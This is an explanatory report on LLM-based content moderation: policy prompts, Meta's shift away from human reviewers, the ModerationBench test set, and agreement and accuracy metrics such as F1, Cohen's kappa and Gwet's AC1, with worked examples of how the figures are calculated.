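# Using large language models as content moderators: writing the policy prompt, fixing the answer format and checking reliability

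## What it means to use a language model as a moderator

Content moderation means deciding whether posts on an online platform break its rules, and what to do about those that do. The platform can delete the post, put a warning over it, show it to fewer people, suspend the account or, in the worst cases, go to the police. First, though, a moderator has to classify the post by deciding which of the categories described in the rules it belongs to, if any. The category the moderator assigns is the post's label. A post that needs no moderation gets the label "safe".

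Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, mainly uses nine labels for posts that need moderation. Four cover nudity and sexual material, and the others cover graphic media, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. The policies behind such labels can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which introduced a test set of 4,000 Bluesky posts called ModerationBench, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words of policy at Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A person who looks at a photograph for a few seconds has no time to consult 26,000 words, and the classifiers that platforms have relied on for years do not take the written rules as input.

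### Rules turned into examples

The oldest moderation software matched patterns. Keyword filters looked for banned words, and hash-matching compared a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files. According to *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), small alterations defeated both methods, and platforms moved on to trained classifiers.

A classifier of this kind learns the rules indirectly, from labelled examples rather than from the written policy. Policy staff write the rules, and someone expands them into guidelines for annotators, who then label a large number of posts by hand. Engineers train a model on these labelled posts, adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until its answers match the annotators' labels closely enough. The model then scores new posts by itself. If the annotators disagreed about a rule, their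 disagreement goes into the training data. If the platform changes a rule, the old labels no longer fit it, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the posts is often impractical. A strength of the method is that, with enough examples, individual labelling mistakes tend to average out.

Bluesky, for example, labels images using commercial classifiers from a company called Hive. The classifiers return a score for each category, and fixed thresholds turn the scores into labels. A self-harm score of at least 0.96, for instance, triggers the self-harm label. This process assigns six of the nine labels. Human moderators assign the other three (rude, intolerance and threat), which depend more on what a person meant.

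Bluesky can make such a system stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold. A lower threshold catches more self-harm but also more harmless pictures. However, a threshold cannot express an exception. Suppose the platform's rules allow posts about recovery, and someone posts a photograph of an arm with old, healed scars under the caption "two years today since I last hurt myself". The exception applies because of the caption, but the score is computed from the image alone.

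### Rules given as text

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer word is often split into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Further training makes the models good at following instructions, so an operator can set a task by describing it in ordinary language. This description is called a prompt, and a prompt that contains moderation rules is a policy prompt. A vision-language model also accepts images, which it converts into numerical vectors and processes together with the vectors that represent the text.

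The model's input normally has two parts. The operator writes the system message, which states the model's role and standing instructions, and the user message usually contains the post to be moderated. Keeping the two separate is sensible when the post's author is a stranger who may try to influence the verdict.

To classify the photograph of the scars, the platform's software makes one call to the model. It fills the system message with a sentence about the task, the definition of each label, the exceptions (including the one for recovery) and an instruction to reply with only the name of one label. It puts the caption and the photograph in the user message. The model generates a few tokens, which spell out "safe", "self-harm" or another label. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Majumdar and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always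 picks the most probable token. An ordinary program then compares the reply with the list of permitted labels and looks up the consequence, such as leaving the post alone or covering it with a warning. The program also needs a rule for replies that match no label. The software sends the entire policy again with the next post, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

We have to test whether the model does answer "safe" here, but its input at least includes both the caption and the exception, which is the main attraction of the method. The other attraction is that rules can be revised quickly. When the platform changes a rule, someone edits the text, and the new version applies from the next call, without new annotation or retraining.

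The drawback of a policy prompt is that it has to convey the whole rule in a single text, whereas a mistake in one of thousands of labelled examples can be outweighed by the rest. Its writers also cannot tell by rereading it whether the model will apply it as they intended. Palla and colleagues, who also tested how much a prompt's layout affects the result, suggest comparing the model's decisions with human ones. Human labels are therefore still needed, but for checking the system instead of training it.

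### Where the idea came from

In August 2023, OpenAI proposed moderating content with GPT-4, then its strongest model. Policy experts would label a small set of posts, and GPT-4 would label the same posts using only the written policy. The experts would then study the disagreements, clarify ambiguous parts of the policy and repeat the process. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, described the simplest form of the method, which is to write a policy document and give it to the model with the text to classify. Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's civic integrity team, were enthusiastic about the method but judged that general-purpose models were too expensive and slow for live moderation at the time.

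A year later, in February 2025, Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the approach "policy-as-prompt". They described language models as working in hybrid arrangements, overseen by human moderators. By May 2025, Meta was making a stronger claim in its quarterly integrity report, that language models were performing "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, quoted the remark in a story about the company's wider automation.

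### Meta's changeover

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. In the announcement, Meta did not say what kind of AI it meant, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as built on large language models. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta said that in an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught twice as much violating material as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

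According to a companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's output with the decisions of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions. Meta deploys the system only if it consistently beats the current methods. Every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which the page does not give.

The changeover then went fast. The Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta wanted to reach 90 percent or more for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. Wallace (2026) gives both figures in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the halfway point in 2025, so the date is a little uncertain. Half of review requests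 is presumably much less than half of all moderation decisions, since older classifiers have long removed posts without human review.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports more of the newspaper's findings. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Informants put the savings in the billions of dollars and saw them as a way to help pay for the company's AI investments, which Meta denies. The models' training material included past decisions by human reviewers in appeals, so Meta's system probably combines the two pipelines, taking some of the policy as text and some, in the old way, as examples. Neither of Meta's March pages describes a prompt.

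In June, employees had already told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and had too little oversight, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected these complaints. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the complaints in the Guardian's report of 25 November, which went further. Staff described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former numbers. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, that posts are wrongly removed, and that the people affected now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed.

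Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are baseless. It said that in its latest tests the new systems on average make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more actual violations. It added that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The employees are close to the work and can see failures that no published statistic would show, but they have not given an error rate, and at Meta's scale even a system that errs less often than people do would make many wrong removals. Meta does give rates, but it is hard to work out what they measure.

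"Mistakes" is the first difficulty. The word could mean harmless posts removed, or it could also include violating posts missed, and the choice makes a surprising difference. Take an invented test in which 13,000 posts break the rules, and in which human reviewers catch 9,100 of them and wrongly remove 900 harmless ones. Let a model find exactly 10 percent more violations and make exactly 13 percent fewer mistakes, counting both kinds:

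| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 9,100 | 10,010 |
| Violating posts missed | 3,900 | 2,990 |
| Harmless posts removed | 900 | 1,186 |
| All mistakes | 4,800 | 4,176 |

Both of Meta's percentages hold in this example, but wrongful removals rise by almost a third, which is what the staff complain about. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the same 13 percent reduction lowers them from 900 to 783. The phrase "when enforcing against violating content" may favour this second reading, but it isn't conclusive.

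An average can also hide differences between categories. If solicitation showed a fall of more than 60 percent in the March tests, the overall figure is 13, and the tests didn't change in between (they may have), then gains in other categories must be much smaller, and some categories may have got worse. A model could also do clearly better than human reviewers in English, worse in Amharic, and still be better on average. In its statement, Meta doesn't specify how many posts it used, how it chose them, which human reviewers it compared the model with, or who decided the right answers.

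Meta's regular statistics help only in part. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of posts the company acted against that did break the rules, estimated by having people relabel a sample. Roughly one action in eleven or twelve was therefore wrong. That figure pools the decisions of people and of all kinds of software, so it cannot show which of them is better, and it leaves out violations that nobody caught. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that less than 0.1 percent of all content produced in one quarter of 2025 was removed in error. This sounds far better than one action in eleven, but the two figures are compatible because the lower one is a share of all content, not just of the posts Meta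 acted against.

In one published result, Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. Prevalence, the estimated share of views that went to such material, fell from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta may well be right about the cause, but changes in labelling can evidently move this measure by about as much. In late 2025 it rose on Instagram from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta explained that rise by changes in how it trained reviewers and ran reviews, which affected how they labelled the samples. The company also said in March that AI would start helping to measure prevalence, with the effect to appear in its next reports, so the method of measurement was changing over the same period.

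The autumn's best-known moderation failures at Meta are weaker evidence about language models than the headlines suggest. On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign took Meta to the electoral court over restrictions on his accounts. Wallace reports that Meta blamed technical errors and automated systems. It first attributed the No Kings suspension to an unusually high rate of activity and, a day later, to a security system that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a language model misjudging a post against written rules, and there is no public evidence that a language model made any of these decisions.

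Members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, probably have the best outside view of the company's system. The Board's co-chairs responded to the announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the system could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, expose human reviewers to less horrible material, and improve moderation in languages that have been badly served. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

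On 1 October the Oversight Board opened its own research project to produce guidance for every company that moderates with language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board says that the work will draw on early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's system. It also asks for public comments on how such models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how well the models work on images and in languages with little training data. Other questions cover what users should learn about a decision, how they should appeal it, and how to test and audit the whole arrangement. The Board has not yet published its report, and because its access is confidential, it is unclear how much of what it has seen of Meta's own testing the report will include.

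## Preparing human-labelled posts and measuring agreement

The usual way to check a policy prompt against human decisions is with a test set, a collection of posts that people have already labelled under the same rules. The model's score depends on how often it matches these reference labels. The check needs more than a handful of memorable posts, because a sentence added to the prompt to fix one mistake can cause others in posts nobody looked at.

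It is best to label these posts before writing the prompt, so that a model's answers can't influence the annotators. Labelling also exposes gaps in the rules. If two careful people read the same definition and reach opposite verdicts, the text probably doesn't settle the case for a model either. Any clarification the annotators write to resolve the disagreement can go into the prompt. The posts that led to such additions should then stay out of the final score, since a prompt tuned on particular posts will do better on them than on new ones. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of which posts to send to human reviewers, kept separate samples for a similar reason, with 200 posts for training, 200 for setting a threshold and 1,000 for the final test.

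### Choosing the posts

Harmful posts are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample contains few of them. A sample selected for harm, however, doesn't show how a model treats other posts. To address this, Majumdar and colleagues drew four samples of about 1,000 Bluesky posts each for ModerationBench and had people label every post.

| Subset | Where the posts came from | What it tests | Unsafe, according to annotators | First-round disagreements |
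|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The public stream, in equal numbers from each month of March to December 2025 | Finding harm in ordinary traffic | 2.7% | 31 |
| Moderated | Posts carrying one of Bluesky's nine labels, balanced across the labels | Recognising what Bluesky caught | 83.7% | 163 |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | Finding what Bluesky missed | 34.6% | 120 |
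| Safe | Verified accounts of organisations | Leaving harmless posts alone | 0% | 0 |

The near-moderated subset took the most work. The team ran 40 million posts through an embedding model, which turned each post into a list of 2,048 numbers so that posts with similar content got similar lists. For each moderated post, they then took the closest match that carried no Bluesky label. According to the dataset card for *ModerationBench*, this subset holds 988 posts because the search left out moderated posts with video. Its 34.6 percent doesn't estimate how much harm Bluesky misses overall, because the team picked these posts for looking like violations, and the method cannot find missed violations that are unlike anything Bluesky has caught.

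The safe subset is easy because its posts come from 194 accounts belonging to news media, scientific and academic bodies, governments and charities. A model that flags a ministry's press release has a serious problem, but one that labels it correctly may still wrongly flag a recovery post or a crude joke between friends. The roughly 800 safe posts in the moderated and near-moderated subsets are a harder and more useful test of over-flagging.

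A platform might hope to skip the labelling and use its own past decisions as the reference. ModerationBench suggests that this would go badly. The annotators called about one in six of the posts that Bluesky had labelled safe, so a model that agreed with them would have lost points against Bluesky's labels. The gap seems widest for the labels that Bluesky's human moderators assign. A second dataset card for *ModerationBench* counts 111 posts in the moderated subset as porn but only 57 as rude and 74 as intolerant, although the sample was balanced by Bluesky's labels. (That card describes the annotation procedure a little differently from the paper, and posts could also move from one harmful category to another, so the missing rude posts did not all become safe.)

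### Labelling them

Two of the study's researchers began by independently labelling a pilot set of 100 posts, using Bluesky's official label definitions rather than their own sense of what is harmful. They then reviewed every disagreement together and used what they learned to write a codebook, a shared set of decision rules for cases the definitions leave open, such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism.

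Using the codebook, the same two people independently labelled the whole collection. They marked each post safe or unsafe and gave the unsafe ones one or more categories. They looked at text and images together and counted a post as unsafe if either alone met a definition. On the random posts they disagreed 31 times. They settled 21 of these cases through discussion, which also led them to refine the guidelines further, and a third author decided the other ten. The third author also decided all the disagreements in the moderated and near-moderated subsets. Most disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, the labels that Bluesky itself leaves to people.

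Precision, recall and F1 in ModerationBench use only the safe-or-unsafe decision. These measures count a threat labelled "rude" as correct, so a platform that treats threats and rudeness differently needs to score the categories as well.

The codebook also creates a small mismatch, because the models were apparently scored against some decision rules that were not in their prompts. Majumdar and colleagues assembled the prompts from Bluesky's published texts and the documentation of Hive, its image-classification supplier, and they do not list the codebook as a source. A platform building its own test can avoid this by copying the codebook's decision rules into the prompt.

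Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not professional moderators. Both annotators also saw each post alone, without the surrounding conversation, the pages it linked to or any information about the account. This context matters a good deal for judging rudeness, since "you absolute idiot" may be abuse or affection depending on the previous message. Bluesky's moderators may have seen that message, so some of the decisions the authors overruled could have been right. Agreement between the annotators doesn't show that their labels are correct, because two colleagues who wrote a codebook together can share a misreading of the policy and agree on the wrong answer.

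In *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,166 image-text pairs, experts could mark a case as "underdetermined" if a missing fact about the audience or purpose might change the outcome. They gave such a case a final label only after adding that fact, for instance that the picture served medical education. This seems more honest than forcing a verdict, and it lets researchers test whether a model can detect missing information.

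The same team saved expert time in a way that calls for more caution. Two language models each labelled every case twice. If the four answers differed, experts reviewed the case and removed it if it was still ambiguous. Where all four agreed, experts audited only a random sample of 300 cases. Errors shared by both models could therefore remain outside that sample, and they would make those models and similar ones look more accurate than they are. Removing ambiguous cases makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than live moderation.

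### Precision, recall and rare violations

Scoring starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are unsafe posts that the model flagged, and false negatives (FN) are unsafe posts that it missed. False positives (FP) are safe posts that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are safe posts that it left alone. Three measures follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are unsafe
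- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A model that flags every post has perfect recall, but on the random posts its precision would be under 3 percent and its F1 about 0.05.

The following table is this report's own calculation. Its counts are chosen to reproduce the scores that Majumdar and colleagues report for Gemma 4, an open-weight model, on random posts when its prompt contains the full policy.

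| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 954 | 962 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Precision is 16/38, or 0.42. Recall is 16/24, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.52. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the model got right, is 97.0 percent, but it is nearly useless for comparing moderators when violations are this rare. A moderator that never flags anything would score 97.6 percent, because it would be right about all 976 safe posts.

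Rarity also explains why precision is so low. The model wrongly flags only 22 of 976 safe posts, or 2.3 percent, but these errors still outnumber its 16 correct flags. With the same error rates on 500 unsafe and 500 safe posts, it would flag about 333 unsafe posts and 11 safe ones, and its precision would rise to 0.97. Precision measured on a collection rich in violations therefore does not carry over to live traffic. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, and at 22 wrongful flags per thousand posts, the model would wrongly flag about 25 million of them.

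### Correcting agreement for chance

People who label posts also need checking against each other, and raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Two annotators who both call nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they ever notice the same violation. Chance-corrected measures try to allow for this. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one formula:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

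Here A is the observed share of posts on which two raters agree, and E is the share on which one would expect them to agree by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two measures differ only in E. For two raters and two labels, let *a* and *b* be the shares of posts that the raters flag, and let *m* be the average of *a* and *b*. Then:

- for Cohen's kappa, E = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)
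- for Gwet's AC1, E = 2*m*(1 − *m*)

For kappa, the chance agreement E is the agreement expected if both raters kept their flagging rates but assigned their flags at random. In the worked example, with the reference labels as one rater and the model as the other, E is 0.024 × 0.038 + 0.976 × 0.962, or about 0.940. This is only 0.060 below perfect agreement. The observed agreement of 0.970 covers half of that gap, so kappa is about 0.50.

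Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, thought that this E was badly estimated when one label is very rare or very common. He held that raters guess on only some cases, and that only those guesses can produce agreement by chance. He approximated the share of guesses by 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is largest when the labels split evenly, and assumed that a guess leads to agreement half the time. Multiplying the two gives E = 2*m*(1 − *m*). In the example, *m* is 0.031, so E falls to 0.060 and AC1 is about 0.97.

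The same thousand decisions therefore give an agreement score of 0.50 or 0.97, depending on how one defines chance agreement. The table below shows the same calculation for the moderator that never flags anything and for the balanced sample.

| | Model, 24 unsafe in 1,000 | Never flags, 24 unsafe in 1,000 | Same model, 500 unsafe in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.822 |
| Precision | 0.42 | undefined | 0.97 |
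| Recall | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, kappa and AC1 are almost the same, but they diverge as one label becomes more common. Kappa can then be low despite high agreement, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that this can happen whenever one outcome exceeds 60 percent, even with only two raters and two outcomes. More than 97 percent of random Bluesky posts are safe, and the article recommends AC1 for data with such a dominant label.

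This advice needs a qualification for moderation, because the moderator that does nothing scores slightly higher on AC1 than the model. Gwet's own illustration has the same problem. Two raters classify 125 people, agree on "positive" for 118 and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94 percent, a statistic closely related to kappa is slightly below zero, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet treats the raters as reliable and the low value as the anomaly. But if the rare category is "violation", the two moderators flagged seven posts between them and never the same one. A trust and safety team would want to know that, and here kappa shows it more clearly than AC1.

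The specialist literature mostly supports using both AC1 and kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that recent language-processing studies with very uneven classes report AC1 alongside kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because switching changes the underlying model of chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that AC1 should not be interpreted on the verbal scale commonly used for kappa. On that scale, set out in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.81 or above is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who invented the scale, admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary.

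Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 between their annotators. The figure seems to pool all four subsets, since 314 disagreements among 3,988 posts, with about 30 percent of the posts unsafe, give almost exactly that value. Pooling raises kappa because it includes easy distinctions, such as telling a university's announcement from pornography, while the distinctions within each subset are harder. If the posts on which both annotators agreed kept their labels, the published counts imply that kappa was at most about 0.62 on random posts, 0.57 on moderated posts and 0.75 on near-moderated ones. It is undefined on the safe posts because nobody flagged any of them. These values are still respectable, but 0.813 is too high an estimate of the agreement to expect on live traffic.

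F1 can also measure the annotators' agreement, since it is the same whichever annotator is treated as the reference. On the random posts, the two annotators agreed on at most 27 unsafe posts and disagreed about 31, so the F1 between them was at most 0.64. The best model score on those posts was 0.60. The comparison is somewhat generous to the model, because adjudication should have produced better labels than either annotator's first attempt, and each annotator would probably match the final labels more closely than they matched each other. Even so, the model's score looks less weak when compared with the agreement between annotators.

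### How much 24 unsafe posts can show

The paper gives the unsafe share of the random posts as 2.7 percent in its main description and 2.4 percent in an appendix. The published recalls fit the lower figure, because values such as 0.67, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.12 correspond to 16, 15, 14 and 3 posts out of 24, and several of them are impossible with 27. The flagging rates in one comparison also correspond to whole numbers of posts only if the total is 988 rather than 1,000. The team probably left 12 posts, three of them unsafe, out of the scoring. Those 12 may have been the posts with video, which the evaluation did not cover.

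The estimate of recall on ordinary traffic depends on about two dozen violating posts, so catching one more or one fewer changes it by about four percentage points. A different random sample of a thousand posts would have contained other violations, some easier and some harder to detect. For a recall of 16 in 24, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.82 by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For a precision of 16 in 38, it runs from 0.28 to 0.58.

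Twenty-four violations are enough to establish large differences. Bluesky's own system caught 3 of them, and the interval for its catch rate, about 0.04 to 0.31, lies below the model's. But 24 are too few to rank two models that caught 16 and 14. Since both models saw the same posts, looking only at the posts on which they differ can sharpen the comparison, but with so few violations there will seldom be many of those.

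Narrowing the interval for recall to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 340 unsafe posts, which means labelling about 14,000 random posts if 2.4 percent are unsafe. The near-moderated subset requires less labelling because about 340 of its 988 posts are unsafe, but those posts resemble violations already caught, so recall may differ on other kinds. A sensible plan is to compare versions of a prompt on a sample enriched with unsafe posts, then estimate performance in use on a random sample as large as the budget allows.

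These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that every reference label is right. That assumption matters a lot for the random posts, because the third author decided ten cases by adjudication in a subset with only 27 unsafe posts. If a few of those decisions had gone the other way, every model's recall would have changed.

### Keeping the disagreement

Adjudication gives each post one settled label, but researchers increasingly question whether that is always the right target. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, cites earlier research arguing that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the item, can persist as more people rate it, and depends partly on who the annotators are. Disagreement can be very common in moderation. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) used comments rated for cyberbullying severity by five annotators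 each, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1 percent of them. If three people call a comment mild, one moderate and one severe, the majority label is "mild" and the other two ratings are lost. The study found that two models with equal accuracy against majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the spread of human answers.

Dropping the disputed posts makes models look better. Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, took 520 text posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label, and two of the authors relabelled them all. The authors agreed with each other on 85 percent of the posts and with Bluesky on 92 and 83 percent. Seven language models agreed with Bluesky on 84 to 89 percent, about as often as the people did. On the posts where Bluesky and both authors were unanimous, the models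 were right 95 to 98 percent of the time for rude posts and 91 to 96 percent for the others. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the first includes the posts that people argue about. (They are also raw agreement, from a collection in which Bluesky had labelled 40 percent of the posts rude.)

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) proposed scoring the two situations separately. The study used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. Several people had answered five questions about the posts. For each question, the researchers computed Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which allows for missing answers. Where alpha reached 0.667, they took the majority answer as correct and computed F1. Alpha was 0.81 for "Is this political?" but only 0.48 for "Is this intolerant?", the question closest to moderation.

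For the questions below the threshold, Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the annotators' answers. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the share of annotators and the share of model runs that gave a particular answer, so lower is better. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the difference is 0.4 and the post contributes 0.16 to the average. On intolerance, the middle-sized model did best in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.17, against 0.31 for the 27-billion one, and the corresponding Qwen 2.5 scores were 0.12 and 0.20. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident, but did not test this.

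The result comes from 300 posts and from models that are now old, so the ranking by size may not hold today. The scores also need a baseline, because a model that answered "50 percent" for every post could never score worse than 0.25, which beats the larger Gemma but is no use to a moderator. The team's other measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two spreads of answers, so it can also favour a model that stays near 50 percent. Neither measure should replace precision and recall for a system that must decide whether to hide a post.

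Some studies let annotators decline to choose. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) asked five people to label examples as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and compared their answers with labels derived from a scoring scheme called DECO. It excluded examples with an "uncertain" majority when it computed agreement with the majority. This is reasonable, but the number of exclusions should appear next to the agreement score, since leaving out the hardest examples tends to raise the score. The study also averaged agreement over all ten pairs of annotators, so readers can compare agreement between people with the agreement between DECO and the majority.

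Some disagreements should be resolved rather than preserved, however. A platform's policy is supposed to give the same answer whoever applies it, so if two annotators differ because a rule is vague, the remedy is to rewrite the rule. As a rough guide to the proportions, discussion settled two-thirds of the disputes over the random posts in ModerationBench, which suggests that those disputes came from oversights or gaps in the guidelines. The other third remained unresolved. A single label is least trustworthy when annotators still disagree after discussion, and a model's "error" on such a post may be a defensible reading of the policy.

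Once the annotators have labelled the posts, recording their disagreement takes almost no extra work. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) sorts posts in moderation datasets by the strength of the majority, from unanimous down to half or less, so that one can report a model's score for each group. *STABLEVAL* (2026) addresses a related risk, that the ranking of competing systems may depend on which annotators labelled the posts. Both analyses require each annotator's original answers, which neither dataset card for ModerationBench lists. The main card lists only the final decision and category for each post, and the second has a field showing whether the annotators were unanimous.

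## Writing the system message and the category definitions

With labelled posts in hand, a platform can write its policy prompt and measure each version against them. The parts of such a prompt are easiest to understand from a real one. Majumdar and colleagues print theirs in an appendix, and the dataset page *ModerationPrompts* offers what appear to be the same prompts as files. Four of the files combine Bluesky's label definitions with different amounts of further policy, a fifth adds example posts, and a sixth covers Meta's rules instead. (The files are also a useful check, because one sentence of the appendix mixes up which version contains Bluesky's community guidelines.)

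### The prompt, part by part

In its longest version, the Bluesky prompt has five parts, in this order:

| Part | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Role and task | System | The model's role, what it has to decide, and an overview of the material that follows |
| Community guidelines | User | Bluesky's principles, what it forbids, and the kinds of expression it protects |
| Labelling policy | User | A definition for each label, with further detail for most of them |
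| The post | User | Its text and image |
| Instructions for the answer | User | How to choose one label, and the format of the reply |

The system message begins by casting the model as "an expert content moderator". Majumdar and colleagues keep this sentence in every version, so their results can't show whether it helps. The task description is more obviously useful. It tells the model to examine both text and image, which matters for posts like the photograph of healed scars with a caption about recovery. It also restricts the model to the labels in the policy. Without that restriction, a model might give a sensible answer, such as "harassment" or "spam", that the program processing it can't handle.

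Each label has a code. S1 to S9 are Bluesky's labels, from porn to threats, S10 is for other unsafe posts, and S0 is for posts that need no moderation. With codes, the program doesn't have to recognise variants of a name. Majumdar and colleagues write both "intolerance" and "intolerant" for the same label, and a model could easily do the same. But if the model gets one digit wrong, it can label a rude post (S8) as a threat (S9), and nothing in the answer reveals the mistake. Asking for both the code and the name would expose such mistakes.

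A subtler problem is that nearly all the definitions are worded as prohibitions, beginning "The social media post shall not", but Bluesky doesn't prohibit everything on the list. Its guidelines permit consensual adult material that carries the right label, so a model could reasonably assign S0 to a pornographic picture because the platform allows it. Majumdar and colleagues try to prevent this by warning in the last part of the prompt that permitted content may still need a label. Definitions worded as "apply this label to posts that contain" would hardly need the warning.

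There are other mismatches between the parts. The system message refers to "labels", but the final instructions allow only one. The system message also tells the model to use the guidelines to decide whether a post needs moderation and the labelling policy to choose the label, while the final instructions tell it to use the labelling policy for both. This makes no difference for most posts, but it can matter for one such as a film still of a murder victim. The guidelines exempt violence in clearly fictional contexts, but the detailed definition of graphic media includes dead bodies played by actors in makeup. The prompt doesn't make clear which passage the model should follow.

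Contradictions like these are easy to miss because each passage makes sense on its own. A team that assembles its prompt from existing documents should read the result from start to finish with a few hard-to-classify posts in mind.

### Definitions, scope lists and exceptions

A label's name often doesn't make its meaning clear. Bluesky, for instance, uses "figurative" for sexually suggestive cartoons and art. Majumdar and colleagues therefore wrote a one-sentence definition for each of the nine labels. They drew on the descriptions in Bluesky's moderation profile and, where those lacked detail, on its developer documentation and the comments in its moderation code.

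A one-sentence definition still leaves many cases open. The prompt defines graphic media as "imagery that is explicit or potentially disturbing, especially regarding violence or gore", and two careful people could disagree about whether that includes a photograph of an open-casket funeral. The detailed version of the prompt has a scope list of what falls under the label. The list includes bodies in a casket and drawings of hangings, which the short definition also doesn't settle.

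However, a scope list can also introduce mistakes. Bluesky has not published the rules that its human moderators follow. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically, Majumdar and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet, turn Hive's documentation into policy points. Hive's categories describe what is visible in a picture, so the list for "sexual" includes women in sports bras with nothing over them. That covers many marathon photographs, although the definition just above the list requires sexual suggestiveness.

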